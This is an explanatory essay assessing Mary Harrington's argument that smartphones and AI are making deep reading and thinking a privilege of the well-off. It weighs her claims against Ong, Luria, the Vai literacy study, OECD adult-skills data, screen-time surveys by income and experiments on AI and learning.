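# Mary Harrington on digital media, AI and "Thinking Is Becoming a Luxury Good"

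## The theory behind the argument, from Walter Ong to Harrington's 2022 essay

Mary Harrington is a British writer and a contributing editor at the online magazine UnHerd who wrote *Feminism Against Progress* (2023). She writes about politics, culture, technology and feminism. Jones and Klemperer (2023) note in *Liberalism's own monster* that she calls her position "Reactionary Feminist". In "Thinking Is Becoming a Luxury Good", published in the New York Times in July 2025, she argued that smartphones are eroding the ability to read and think at length, and that the poor will lose the most.

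That argument depends on a distinction between being able to read and having the habit of deep reading. Deep reading means sustained, attentive reading of long texts, along with the concentration and inference it trains. Writers who worry that this habit is being lost use the term "post-literacy" for a condition in which most people can read but get most of their information from video, images and short text. Harrington draws on two earlier writers for the theory behind this worry. Walter Ong argued in 1982 that writing changes how people think, and Adam Garfinkle argued in 2020 that liberal democracy needs people who think in that way.

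### Ong on speech, writing and print

Ong, an American Jesuit and literary scholar, set out his theory in *Orality and Literacy* (1982). "More than any other single invention," he wrote, "writing has transformed human consciousness." He held that literate people think in ways that would be impossible without writing, even when they are talking.

Walter Ong asks his readers to imagine a society in which nobody has ever looked anything up. In the extract New Learning Online publishes as *Ong on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, he starts from the fact that a spoken word is gone as soon as it is said. People in such a society keep only the knowledge they can remember and repeat. Several of Ong's nine marks of oral thought follow from this. Speakers join clauses with "and" instead of subordinating one to another. For example, the opening of Genesis has nine introductory "ands" in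 the Douay Bible of 1610, which stays close to the Hebrew, and two in the New American Bible of 1970, whose translators preferred "when", "then" and "thus". Speakers also rely on set phrases (the brave soldier, the sturdy oak), which help the memory. They repeat themselves because a listener whose mind has wandered cannot glance back up the page. They honour the old people who know the stories and are wary of intellectual experiment, because whatever nobody repeats is soon lost.

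The remaining marks of oral thought concern the distance between a thinker and the subject. Ong says oral cultures keep knowledge close to daily human life and have nothing as neutral as a list. They treat talk as a contest, in which a speaker uses a proverb to challenge the hearer to top it with another. Their members learn by identifying with a subject, let go of memories they no longer need, and apply concepts to practical situations more than to abstract ones.

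Writing changes this because text stores what people once had to remember, which frees their minds to speculate. Handwriting is also about a tenth as fast as speech, so a writer has time to rearrange a thought while setting it down. Above all, writing separates the knower from the known, which Ong regards as the condition of objectivity. Print takes this further. It makes dictionaries possible, and with them the idea that a word has a definition apart from the occasions when people use it. It also lowers the standing of elders who repeat the past, in favour of younger people who have discovered something.

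Ong called the culture of radio, television and other electronic media "secondary orality." These media bring back the shared occasions, sense of belonging to a group, attention to the present moment and even the formulas of older speech, but their audiences can read and the media themselves depend on writing. The essayist Sam Kriss, in a passage quoted in Longreads' *Politics After Literacy* (2026), finds one of the traits Ong described in video streamers, who say a phrase six or seven times before moving on.

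Later writers need this idea more than they need the account of purely oral societies, since no smartphone user lives in a world without writing, but Ong gave it only a few pages. He also drew no political conclusions, writing that the political and social side of the shift was only an indirect concern of a book about "mentality". His admirers have gone further. In *Why Reading Matters*, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded from Ong that human rights, logic and the notion of an independent self all came from the written word.

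### Luria's villagers and the Vai

Ong relied on the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria for evidence that literacy alters reasoning. In 1931 Luria travelled to villages in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the Soviet government was forcing herders and peasants into collective farms and teaching many of them to read. Only some villagers had taken lessons, so he could compare people from much the same background.

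Kriss retells the results in Jacobin's *Politics after literacy* (2026). In one task, Luria told his subjects that all bears in the Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Everyone with any literacy education, even those Luria described as barely literate, answered easily. Villagers who had never learned to read declined to answer because they had not been to Novaya Zemlya and so could not say. After much prodding, a man named Rustam said that an acquaintance, now dead, had been to Siberia and had reported bears there, but had not said what kind.

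Luria rightly did not take this for stupidity, and insisted that the villagers judged very well in matters that concerned them directly. But they would not accept a stranger's premises just to answer a question. There is some sense in declining to describe bears one has not seen, but reasoning from a supposition is close to what Ong means by abstract thought, and the gap between the groups was stark.

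The cause of the gap is harder to identify. Kriss credits a few years of basic literacy teaching, but the five groups Luria describes in *The Making of Mind* differed in more than reading. He contrasts two groups, illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants working their own land, with three others: collective-farm activists, who had experience of planning production and distributing labour, women at a teachers' school, and women on short courses for kindergarten teachers. The kindergarten trainees as a rule had no formal schooling and almost no training in literacy, yet Luria expected them, too, to think in the new way because they had joined the new economy. He reports that abstract names for shapes became more common ("square" where a villager might see a mirror), and links the change to literacy classes or to experience of collective farming, without choosing between them.

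He had no reason to choose. The thesis of his school, as Cole (1988) states it, was that historically developing, culturally mediated practical activity determines how the mind works, and reading was one part of that activity. He also had a stake in the outcome. According to Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to Luria's book, Luria went to Central Asia in search of support for a new psychological theory and of evidence that the socialist order brought intellectual benefits. (The critics in Moscow disliked his conclusions anyway.)

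Michael Cole, the American psychologist who wrote that foreword, later helped to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. He and Sylvia Scribner worked in Liberia among the Vai, who have their own script, dating from the nineteenth century. Vai people learn it informally from friends and relatives and use it for letters and records. Some also read Arabic, learned through Qur'anic study, some read English, learned in Western-style schools, and many do not read at all. Scribner and Cole could therefore test people who could read but had never been to a Western-style school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981) they reported that knowing the Vai script did not by itself generally improve performance on tasks of abstract sorting and logical reasoning. Schooling made more difference, especially to how well people explained their answers. Knowing the script did help with narrower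 skills close to its everyday uses. For example, Vai readers, who were used to writing letters, were better at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it.

This weakens Ong's claim but does not refute it. If reading alone reorganised the mind, unschooled Vai readers should have performed like Luria's collective farmers, and on the whole they did not. A defender can reply that the Vai used their script for letters and ledgers and did not have many books in it, so the study doesn't show what years of reading long texts might do. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim. The effect now comes from what people do with reading, over a long time and usually with teachers. Harrington's version is compatible with this because it concerns deep reading, but Luria's results don't support it, because many of the people who solved the riddle of the bears could barely read.

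In *Mir McLuhanism*, the economist Arnold Kling finds the account of literacy and the mind in Ong's tradition plausible, but says its proponents do not test their hypotheses rigorously or look for natural experiments. The Vai provided an unusually good natural experiment, and the results gave the theory little support.

### From deep reading to democracy

Garfinkle, an American political scientist and essayist, added the political argument that Ong had left out. He made it in "The Erosion of Deep Literacy," published in the journal *National Affairs* in 2020, and restated it in *The Age of Spectacle, No. 13* in 2024. He argues that deep readers test a text against what they already know. This habit trains inference, patience, planning and the ability to imagine the mind of someone unlike oneself. After Gutenberg, printing and Protestant schooling spread the habit widely enough to shape public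 argument and, eventually, liberal institutions. Garfinkle argues that screens are now breaking the habit. Citizens who have lost it or never had it struggle with the abstractions that policy requires and respond to images and simple stories. He expects authority to gather again around a "great" leader.

In the later version he even says that one may define right-wing populism as mass mobilisation, beyond the usual level of political apathy, that falls below the mean of deep literacy. Populists would then be poor readers by definition, and no survey could show otherwise. The definition cannot settle whether people who read little in fact vote for populists, or whether they do so because they read little.

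The historical step is also open to dispute. The British journalist James Marriott, who shares Garfinkle's alarm, concedes in Literary Hub's *How Newspapers Helped Democratize Knowledge and Civic Participation* (2026) that literacy does not by itself create a more just political order. His example is Germany, which was reputed at the start of the twentieth century to be one of the most literate and civilised countries. This shows only that literacy is not sufficient for democracy, and Garfinkle could reply that his argument requires only that it be necessary. In Jacobin's *Literacy Is Another Casualty of the Decline of Democracy* (2026), a review of Marriott's book, John Livesey raises a more serious objection. He treats mass literacy as a by-product of the twentieth century's struggles for mass democracy, and attributes the loss of interest in reading to elites taking back control of public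 life. If he is right, Garfinkle has cause and effect the wrong way round. Both accounts predict that reading and democracy will rise and fall together, so the fact that they do doesn't help decide between them.

### Harrington on the "marketplace of ideas"

Harrington took up Garfinkle's argument in an essay for UnHerd in early September 2022. The conservative American magazine National Review had accused her of promoting authoritarianism because she had suggested that Caesarism, or rule by a strongman, might be the least bad option for the West. She replied that she would be delighted to have the old settlement back, but thought liberal democracy was probably doomed for structural reasons that were the fault of neither left nor right. Western societies, she argued, had stopped producing the kind of people who founded it.

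Harrington took from Garfinkle the argument that long reading gives people a store of connected knowledge to think with, and builds the capacity for abstract thought, an inner life and a belief in objective standards. Reading online rewards people for skipping between sources, and trains them to filter information instead of concentrating. She concluded that "we can also kiss goodbye to the 'marketplace of ideas'", the liberal notion that open debate lets better opinions drive out worse ones. This might have seemed plausible, she wrote, when everyone aspired to long, deliberative reasoning within a broadly shared moral framework. Among people who read fragments quickly and watch one another react in real time, open debate speeds up conspiracy theories and "purity spirals". She also saw free speech as an ideal suited to a time when information was scarce. Young people who have grown up with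 too much information, and have seen how foul strangers can be online, may well value a moderator more than free speech.

Harrington next expected a politics that takes place before anyone votes. Campaigners would stop trying to win debates and instead try to fix their terms through guidelines, school curricula, international standards and treaties, while elections continued as a kind of ritual. She quotes Garfinkle's forecast of a great leader with apparent approval, but ends by predicting power hidden behind impersonal procedure, and does not remark on the difference. Her early examples are emissions treaties, Covid lockdowns and the freezing of protesters' bank accounts in Canada. She developed the forecast of impersonal power in her later essays on AI, beginning with one on ChatGPT that December.

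Her main survey evidence came from the think tank Onward, which found support for democratic norms falling with each generation in Britain and dropping sharply among people under 44. Onward named always-online culture as a key factor. Harrington, then in her early forties, added that her own household had gone online when she was 18, so the sharp drop begins at about the age of the first people to have had the internet in their youth. The coincidence is suggestive, but her figures group people by age, not by what or how they read. She also mentions in passing that the new government's first move had been to pile more debt on younger taxpayers, which could cause disaffection regardless of their reading habits.

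The essay found sympathetic readers on the American right. The American Conservative's *Our Post-Democratic Future?* drew on it to suggest that democracy might disappear democratically, because most people no longer wanted it.

### Jacobs's question

Alan Jacobs, an American literary scholar, published a scathing reply on 7 September 2022. He wrote sarcastically of the happy age when everyone sat around reading Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Then he asked what percentage of people in France in 1900, England in 1850, China in 1800 or the United States in 1950 had ever read a book, how demanding those books were, and whether pupils who were assigned them at school actually read them. He argued that no one should compare the present with the past without these figures, which are hard to find. But when Harrington later predicted that universities without deep reading would produce a more moral and less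 analytical kind of knowledge, Jacobs wrote that he thought she was right.

Jacobs had already raised this objection to Garfinkle in May 2020, in a post quoted at length in Wenatchee the Hatchet's *Alan Jacobs is skeptical about a "deep literacy" longform lament* (2020). He asked what level deep literacy had declined from, and when the decline began. Garfinkle had written that Protestants ordained compulsory schooling for all children. Jacobs countered with a 1984 article on Germany, which concluded that the early Lutherans cared more about teaching the catechism, which they did aloud, than about general literacy. In East Prussia, one of the poorest rural areas, 10 per cent of peasants could sign their names in 1750, 25 per cent in 1765 and 40 per cent in 1800. Perhaps a third to a half of school-age German children attended school in the second half of the century. Signing one's name takes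 far less skill than deep reading, so if most East Prussian peasants still could not do it in 1800, deep readers among them must have been rare.

Figures from the book trade are more encouraging. The number of titles for sale at Leipzig, the largest book market in Germany, grew by more than half between 1740 and 1770 and more than doubled between 1770 and 1800. Marriott, in *The dawn of the post-literate society*, calls the "reading revolution" the greatest transfer of knowledge to ordinary men and women in history. But a count of titles measures what publishers offered, not how many people bought the books or whether they read them with the attention that Garfinkle has in mind.

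None of this answers Jacobs's question about 1850 or 1950, and Harrington's essay contains no figures for those years either. She could reply that she wrote that people *aspired* to deliberative reasoning, and an ideal can govern public life even when most people fall short of it. Jacobs anticipated something like this in 2020, when he asked whether the health of a society depends on the number of its deep readers or on their influence. If it depends on their influence, Harrington needs evidence about politicians, editors and judges, and the online habits of everyone under 44 matter much less than she supposed.

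Jacobs also thought both essays tacitly assumed that people without phones would be reading books, which he did not believe for a second. The American figures that Newport reports partly support each side. The proportion of adults who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28 per cent in 2004, three years before the first iPhone, to 16 per cent in 2023, as one would expect if screens had replaced books for some people. But 72 per cent were already not reading for pleasure on a given day in 2004, so any time phones later took from them on such a day came from other activities.

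## The July 2025 op-ed and the evidence for it

In "Thinking Is Becoming a Luxury Good", Harrington developed the worry in her 2022 essay into an argument about class, this time citing test scores and screen-time figures. Blanco (2025) summarises the op-ed for the website ChessBase in *Thinking as a luxury good*. Harrington recalls her own Waldorf school, which discouraged television in favour of reading and outdoor play. IQ scores used to rise steadily, she writes, but literacy is now falling among adults and children across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and falling fastest among the less privileged. She blames a post-literate culture of short videos and images, arguing that deep reading is a learned skill that reshapes the brain and that digital platforms train people to scan instead.

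Harrington then compares digital media to junk food. Everyone is exposed to the temptation, but well-off families can limit screens or pay for a school that does, and poorer families often cannot. In passages quoted in The Weekly Sift's *Shaping Ourselves*, she predicts that long-form literacy may soon belong to "elite subcultures", and that an electorate without it will be "more tribal, less rational" and open to conspiracy theories. According to Blanco, she expects demagogues to profit because a short clip that humiliates an opponent will take the place of an argument.

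Both accounts describe an op-ed about smartphones and short video. A student's opinion piece in the Skyline Post mentions "AI slop" when paraphrasing the op-ed, but Harrington makes her claims about chatbots in other essays.

### Falling literacy scores

Average IQ scores in many rich countries rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Test publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so the rise shows only when people take an old version of a test and beat the old average. The gains were largest on puzzles about abstract patterns and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. A fall in literacy is therefore not the same as a reversal of the Flynn effect, because people could get worse at reading while staying just as good at the puzzles.

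The best evidence for the fall is the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. According to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), the second round, in 2023, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Twenty-seven of them had taken part in the first round, in most cases 11 years earlier. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* shows that average literacy rose significantly in only two places, Finland (by 15 points) and Denmark (by 9). It fell significantly in 11 and held steady in 14. The largest falls were in Poland (31 points), Lithuania (28), Korea (23) and New Zealand (21), though the OECD advises caution about Poland because many people there answered in unusual patterns. For scale, the middle proficiency levels in the OECD's *Insights and Interpretations* (2024) are each 50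 points wide.

In most of these countries the average did not fall, so "falling across the OECD" is too strong for adults. The evidence better supports Harrington's claim about who lost most. The gap in literacy between the top and bottom tenths of adults widened in 17 of the 27 places. In the United States, France, Italy and Japan, scores fell at the bottom and did not change at the top. In Germany, Estonia and Flanders, they fell at the bottom and rose at the top. By 2023 the United States and Singapore had the largest inequalities in both literacy and numeracy.

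The pattern by education is similar. Among adults who had not completed upper secondary school, literacy fell in every country with comparable figures except Canada, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Spain and Sweden, by between 12 points in Flanders and 46 in Lithuania. Among people with a degree or other tertiary qualification, it fell in 13 places and rose only in Finland. Some of this is due to selection. As more people finish school, those who do not become a smaller and weaker group, while graduates become a more mixed one, so both averages can fall without anyone reading worse than before. The comparison between the top and bottom tenths does not have this problem, so the widening gap there is better evidence.

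Immigration and ageing explain some of the decline. When the OECD reweighted the 2023 sample to match the earlier population by age, sex and immigrant background, the results changed only modestly in most countries. But Austria's fall shrank from 11.9 points to 5.6 and France's from 6.7 to 5, and neither was statistically significant after the adjustment.

None of these scores measures deep reading. For the second round, the OECD gave more weight to digital texts, to material from several sources, and to judging whether information is accurate and relevant. A person could do well on such tasks without reading novels. The survey also starts at age 16, so it doesn't support the part of Harrington's claim about children. The timing fits her argument in some countries. Average literacy in the United States and Czechia was stable from the 1990s to the first round and fell only afterwards. But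 the OECD describes adult literacy since the 1990s as relatively stable overall. Later publications, including the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026), draw on the same 2023 tests.

### Wolf on reading, Newport on distraction

Harrington relies on Maryanne Wolf, an American scholar of reading, for the claim that reading reshapes the brain. Children pick up speech from the people around them, but nobody is born with a brain circuit for reading. Each learner has to build one out of areas that serve vision and speech, and needs years of practice before the circuit works fast enough to leave attention free for inference and reflection. If so, a society can lose deep reading by failing to pass it on.

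This is a sound basis for worry, but "reshapes the brain" adds less to the case than it seems to, because practicing almost anything, even juggling, changes the brain. Harrington needs to show that the capacity for long thought in general depends on reading long texts, and a change in the brain alone does not show that. The Vai study gives reason for caution, since it found that learning to read did not by itself make people better at abstract reasoning.

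In *The King and the Swarm*, a First Things essay on monarchy and technocracy, Harrington makes a bolder claim and credits it to Wolf. She writes that the Greek alphabet "especially concentrates neurological activity in the logical, systematizing left brain", and that the spread of literacy therefore made linear, analytic thought more normal. The claim about the brain is partly right. Most people process language mainly in the left hemisphere, so reading relies on it too, and Chinese characters appear to draw more on the right hemisphere than alphabetic words do. But reasoning draws on both hemispheres, and the idea of a logical left brain and an intuitive right brain comes from popular psychology. Knowing where in the brain a reader recognises words therefore tells us very little about how well they argue.

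The OECD scores allow a crude check. Japan, which writes with Chinese characters and two syllabaries, was one of the five countries that did best in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. Korea, which has an alphabet, scored below average in all three. The comparison cannot settle the matter because the two countries differ in many other ways, but analytic skill plainly does not require an alphabet. Harrington's argument would be little weaker without the claim, because deep reading could train concentration in any script.

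In the passage on distraction quoted by The Weekly Sift, Harrington cites Newport's book *Deep Work* (2016) on how apps and notifications compete for people's attention, and concludes that the resulting habits form us "neurologically for skimming, pattern recognition and distracted hopping from text to text". The first point hardly needs a citation, since companies that sell advertising have good reason to keep people looking. It would take experiments to show whether the habit persists once the phone is in another room, and *Deep Work* is a book of advice about organising one's working life. In First Things, she counts the pattern recognition as a gain and says that digital reading makes people less analytic without making them "dumber" in an absolute sense. Her evidence for the gain is her own observation and one teacher's report about students.

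### Screen time by family income

Harrington writes that in one 2019 study, American tweens and teenagers from families with incomes below $35,000 a year spent about two hours more a day on screens than those from families with incomes above $100,000. Her figures match those in *The Common Sense Census* (Rideout and Robb, 2019), a nationally representative survey of more than 1,600 people aged 8 to 18 for the non-profit Common Sense Media. The gap was an hour and 50 minutes among 8- to 12-year-olds and an hour and 43 minutes among teenagers, so "about two hours" rounds up slightly.

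Common Sense Media's *The Common Sense Census* (2022) repeated the survey in autumn 2021 and found larger gaps. The organisation also surveys parents of children aged eight and under. Morris (2017) reported the income figures from an earlier edition of that survey, and Motherly's *40% of 2-year-olds now have their own tablet* reports those from the 2025 edition.

| Edition | Age group | Lower income (hours:minutes a day) | Higher income | Gap |
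|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8 and under | 3:29 | 1:50 | 1:39 |
| 2019 | 8 to 12 | 5:49 | 3:59 | 1:50 |
| 2019 | 13 to 18 | 8:32 | 6:49 | 1:43 |
| 2021 | 8 to 12 | 7:32 | 4:21 | 3:11 |
| 2021 | 13 to 18 | 9:19 | 7:16 | 2:03 |
| 2025 | 8 and under | 3:48 | 1:52 | 1:56 |

The gap is real and recurs, but it is less clear whether it is growing. The jump among 8- to 12-year-olds came during the pandemic. The figures for young children moved by only 17 minutes in eight years, and the definition of "lower income" changed over that period from under $30,000 to under $50,000. Among teenagers in 2021, the middle-income group had the highest figure, at 9 hours 34 minutes, so the divide was between the richest families and everyone else.

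These totals also include television and console games as well as phones, and they count an hour twice if a child uses two screens at once. Television programmes, on any device, made up the largest part of the income gap in 2021, with lower-income children and teenagers watching 34 minutes a day more than higher-income ones. Gaming accounted for another 27 minutes and online video for 21. On social media, the difference between lower- and higher-income teenagers was 11 minutes and not statistically significant. Because so much of the gap is television, it is weak evidence for an op-ed about TikTok.

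Direct measurements of phone use point to a smaller difference, at least in school. Education Research Report's *Smartphone Use During School Hours by US Youth* (2026) describes a study that tracked Android phone use with an app. American adolescents spent more than an hour of the school day on their phones, and those from low-income households spent 12 to 20 minutes more than others. The researchers did not assess the reasons.

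The same 2021 survey asked about reading for pleasure, which is closer to Harrington's subject. In the higher-income group, 31 per cent of children read daily, compared with 21 per cent in the lower-income group. But lower-income children averaged 42 minutes of reading a day and higher-income children 34, a difference that was not statistically significant, and roughly equal shares of both groups said they enjoyed reading a lot. Among children who read on a given day, those in the lower-income group read for longer, two hours compared with an hour and 20 minutes. These results give her thesis some support but fall far short of showing that reading is an elite subculture.

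### What the link with attention and memory can show

Harrington adds that children with more than two hours of recreational screen time a day have worse working memory, processing speed, attention, language skills and executive function (roughly, the ability to plan and resist impulses). This is a correlation, and poverty may explain it instead. If poor children spend more time on screens, as she argues, then heavy users will on average be poorer, and poverty can hold children back in ways unrelated to screens. Attention problems may also lead to more screen time, because a parent may hand a tablet more often to a child who cannot sit still.

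University College London data on two-year-olds show that heavy screen use often occurs alongside other disadvantages. The poorest fifth of children had 179 minutes of screen time a day, compared with 97 for the richest fifth, and children in harder circumstances also spent less time looking at books with someone at home. Emotional and behavioural difficulties were more than twice as common among the heaviest users as among the lightest (39 per cent against 17). Researchers can adjust for income and parents' education, but not for factors they haven't measured, such as how tired the parents are.

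*Study Links Early Childhood Screen Time To Lower Academic Performance* (2025) summarises research on more than 3,300 children whose screen habits were recorded at about five and a half. Each extra hour a day was associated with 9 to 10 per cent lower odds of reaching a higher level in reading and maths at grade three, and in maths at grade six. Because the viewing came before the tests, the scores cannot have caused it, but differences between families could still have caused both. The tests also measured schoolwork, not memory or attention. The links were similar for television and tablets, which suggests that any harm from screens predates the smartphone. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to reduce screen time for a random group of children and then compare their results with the others'.

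The two-hour threshold is another problem for Harrington's argument. In 2019 only about a third of 8- to 12-year-olds and a fifth of teenagers stayed within it. In higher-income families, the younger group averaged roughly four hours a day and teenagers roughly seven. If more than two hours a day damages the mind, most well-off American teenagers are being damaged too.

### How far the junk food comparison goes

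Harrington's comparison holds only if rich parents protect their children and poor parents are less able to. As evidence that rich parents do so, she cites Bill Gates and Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, who have spoken about limiting their children's screen use. She also cites parents who make nannies sign "no phone" contracts and parents who choose Waldorf schools. These are anecdotes about a very small group, but surveys show a smaller difference in the same direction. Pew Research Center found that 36 per cent of lower-income American parents think it acceptable for a child to own a smartphone before the age of 12, against 18 per cent of upper-income parents. The Voice's *How parents manage screen time for kids, AI chatbots* reports that 31 per cent of lower-income parents say their own child has one, against 16 per cent of upper-income parents.

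Those figures only partly fit the comparison. Fresh food usually costs more than junk food, whereas refusing a child a phone saves money and a library book is free. The alternatives to a phone can be expensive, such as a babysitter, a football club or a parent who is home at four o'clock. The student in the Skyline Post recognises this more clearly than Harrington does in her examples, and asks for art classes and activities instead of restrictions. The Pew answers also concern what parents find acceptable, not what they can afford to prevent. Poor households may also rely on a phone for more tasks. In 2021, 67 per cent of lower-income children had a computer at home, compared with 94 per cent of higher-income children.

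Still, the comparison is right that if companies make a product hard to put down, the families with the most spare time and money will find it easiest to resist. Talk of personal discipline leaves this out. The evidence supports a difference of degree, since American children of every income group spend hours a day on screens and those from rich families spend somewhat fewer.

### Whether devices are widening the gap

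Harrington, citing Wolf, acknowledges that reading skill and income were linked long before smartphones. Her thesis therefore holds only if the reading gap between rich and poor is growing because of devices.

The first condition holds in many countries. The bottom tenth fell further behind the top in 17. In 14 countries, the gap widened between adults with a university-educated parent and adults whose parents had not completed upper secondary school. This second gap narrowed only in Spain and the Slovak Republic. The OECD uses parents' education as a proxy for social background, so this is the closest the survey comes to Harrington's point about privilege. The widening of this gap is smaller in most countries after adjusting for people's own schooling and other characteristics, which suggests that part of it reflects changes in who belongs to each group.

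The argument is weakest on the second condition because of the ages of the people whose scores fell. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, so nobody over 34 in 2023 had spent any part of childhood with one. If unequal shielding of children had caused the decline, the losses should be concentrated among the young. In Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland and the Slovak Republic, people aged 16 to 24 did score much lower than their predecessors. But that age group's scores fell in only eight countries and rose in England, Finland and Norway, while the scores of 55- to 65-year-olds fell in 12. In ten places, including England, France, Germany, Japan and Korea, the decline among people with little schooling was mainly among those aged 45 to 65, the youngest of whom were about 29 when the iPhone went on sale.

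Harrington could answer that adults have phones too, and that a man who gave up newspapers at 50 may read worse at 60, which is quite possible. The OECD found that literacy falls with age nearly everywhere, but at very different rates. People in Korea and Poland lost around 40 points between their late forties and about 60, while people in Flanders lost only 11. Reading habits might explain some of that variation, as might work or adult education. But this would be a different thesis, about how adults spend their free time, and the nannies and Waldorf schools would be irrelevant to it.

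The numeracy results also fit her argument poorly. Numeracy rose in eight countries and fell in seven, and in Singapore it rose by 17 points while literacy stayed flat. A general loss of concentration should damage arithmetic and chart reading too. The scores look more like a problem with reading in particular, which would support her fears about books better than her title's claim about thinking. Smartphones are everywhere, yet the spread of literacy scores did not change significantly in Canada, England, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain or Sweden. Either the effect of phones is small or something in those countries offsets it. The OECD breaks down its results by age, schooling, sex, migration and parents' education, but not by phone use, so it is impossible to tell which from the survey.

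Harrington's case best fits the United States, where the weakest readers fell behind and poorer children have more screen time. But these two findings come from different surveys of different people, and the screen-time finding is partly about television.

The same doubts apply to her political forecast. She says it will happen if the loss of long-form thought continues to its end, and adds that it may already sound familiar. But if declining literacy is making electorates more tribal, the first voters to examine in much of Europe are people in their fifties who left school early, and they learned to read from paper.

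## AI and political power in her essays, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Harrington predicted that power would be hidden behind impersonal procedure, and three months later ChatGPT seemed to her suited to that purpose. OpenAI had released it at the end of November, and more than a million people tried it within a week. On 15 December Harrington (2022) published an essay in UnHerd on what it would do to writing and authority.

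### Chatbots and the consensus view

She wrote partly from experience, having spent 15 years producing corporate blogs, press releases and website copy before she became a journalist. She thought machines would soon take much of that work. She expected some of the people who did it to check facts instead, because a language model cannot judge whether its output makes sense. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had already temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers as too unreliable. She expected other writers to depend on wealthy patrons, as most had before print.

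Her larger claim was that, in deciding what counts as common knowledge, the people who set chatbots' limits now matter more than the people who merely speak. Authors were the guardians of a shared culture in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, she argued, but a chatbot can summarise the accepted view of almost any topic faster than they can, and so replaces them as curator of the consensus. The writer James Poulos calls setting these limits "catechising the bots". As an example of a chatbot without them, Harrington gave Microsoft's Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was saying "Nazi things" within a day. She thought human writers would keep whatever chatbots could not do or their makers would not permit, such as memes, jokes, hints, esoteric knowledge and forbidden opinions.

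Tay is evidence against part of this argument. A chatbot will readily say forbidden things if its owner lets it, so human writers will be the only ones saying them only as long as companies stop their chatbots from doing so. The point about jokes relied on reports about a model that was then two weeks old.

In the essay, Harrington also named a political divide between "Caesarists", who trust the judgement of individuals, and "Swarmists", who trust the combined output of the system. The swarm is her term for rule by a diffuse class of officials and automated systems, with no identifiable person in charge. In 2022 she said the divide was less about despotism than about whether individual judgement had any value, "despite (or perhaps because of) its mess and bias and partiality", but by 2025 she was asking who should rule.

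### Whether AI extends thinking or replaces it

In a later essay, Harrington described AI as a set of modelling and prediction tools that find patterns in very large datasets, not as a kind of cognition in its own right. She called it one of the "extensions of man", a phrase from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, and saw it as a means of extending cognition. Jacobs, who had mocked her 2022 essay on democracy, quoted the passage in *the irrelevance of thinking* and disagreed. He wrote that language models simulate the products of thinking so that companies can package and sell them, and that the thinking that would normally come first is irrelevant to the business.

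Jacobs is right about a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, since that student has not extended any faculty. But another student might ask the same chatbot why an argument fails and then argue back, which is closer to what Harrington describes. She also sees a risk in extension. McLuhan held that a technology numbs the faculty it extends, and Harrington fears that people who hand their memory and judgement to AI will lose them. In a post quoted on Bob Wiseman's website under the title *bifurcation*, she calls AI, if misused, "the greasy chute to cognitive atrophy". She says a split is already visible between people who enjoy its benefits without giving in to its temptations and people who drift. The op-ed makes a similar point about phones, but there the split follows family income.

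In First Things, Harrington cites a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University as evidence on AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. For each one, they said whether they had thought critically and whether mental activities such as analysis or evaluation had taken more or less effort with AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers who had more confidence in themselves reported more.

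Harrington writes that higher reliance on AI correlates with less critical thinking. This is close to the survey's finding, but the main predictor was confidence in the tool. More importantly, nobody tested the workers' thinking. Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe their own minds, and they point out that someone who leaves AI text unedited may have judged it carefully first. Many workers also said that their effort had moved from producing material to checking it. A single survey cannot show whether anyone's ability has atrophied.

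Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for relying on an external aid, such as a shopping list, to make a task less mentally demanding. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites three experiments, each with 172 participants, in which offloading improved immediate performance but lowered scores on a surprise memory test. Chatbots may be a special case because, unlike calculators, they can also compose the user's argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats this as an open question.

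The strongest evidence for Harrington's view comes from Liu (2026), *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but when they later worked alone, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers, so they never experience working through a difficulty. Because AI access was assigned at random, differences in ability or background cannot easily explain the result. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* summarises a smaller experiment by Shen and Tamkin with a similar result. Among 52 developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, those with AI scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let it write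 the code.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words, and randomly assigned which students could use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays unaided.

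How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most users asked it for explanations, and they did better than the control group on both tests. The 9 per cent who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use it, so those who delegated may have been less interested from the start.

Time may explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. In the Contractor and Reyes trial, nobody could end the session before 50 minutes, and both groups spent about the same time learning. At home, a student can stop as soon as the chatbot gives an answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The tasks also differed. A chatbot can explain gene editing to a student, but students who let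 it solve their problems don't practise solving them.

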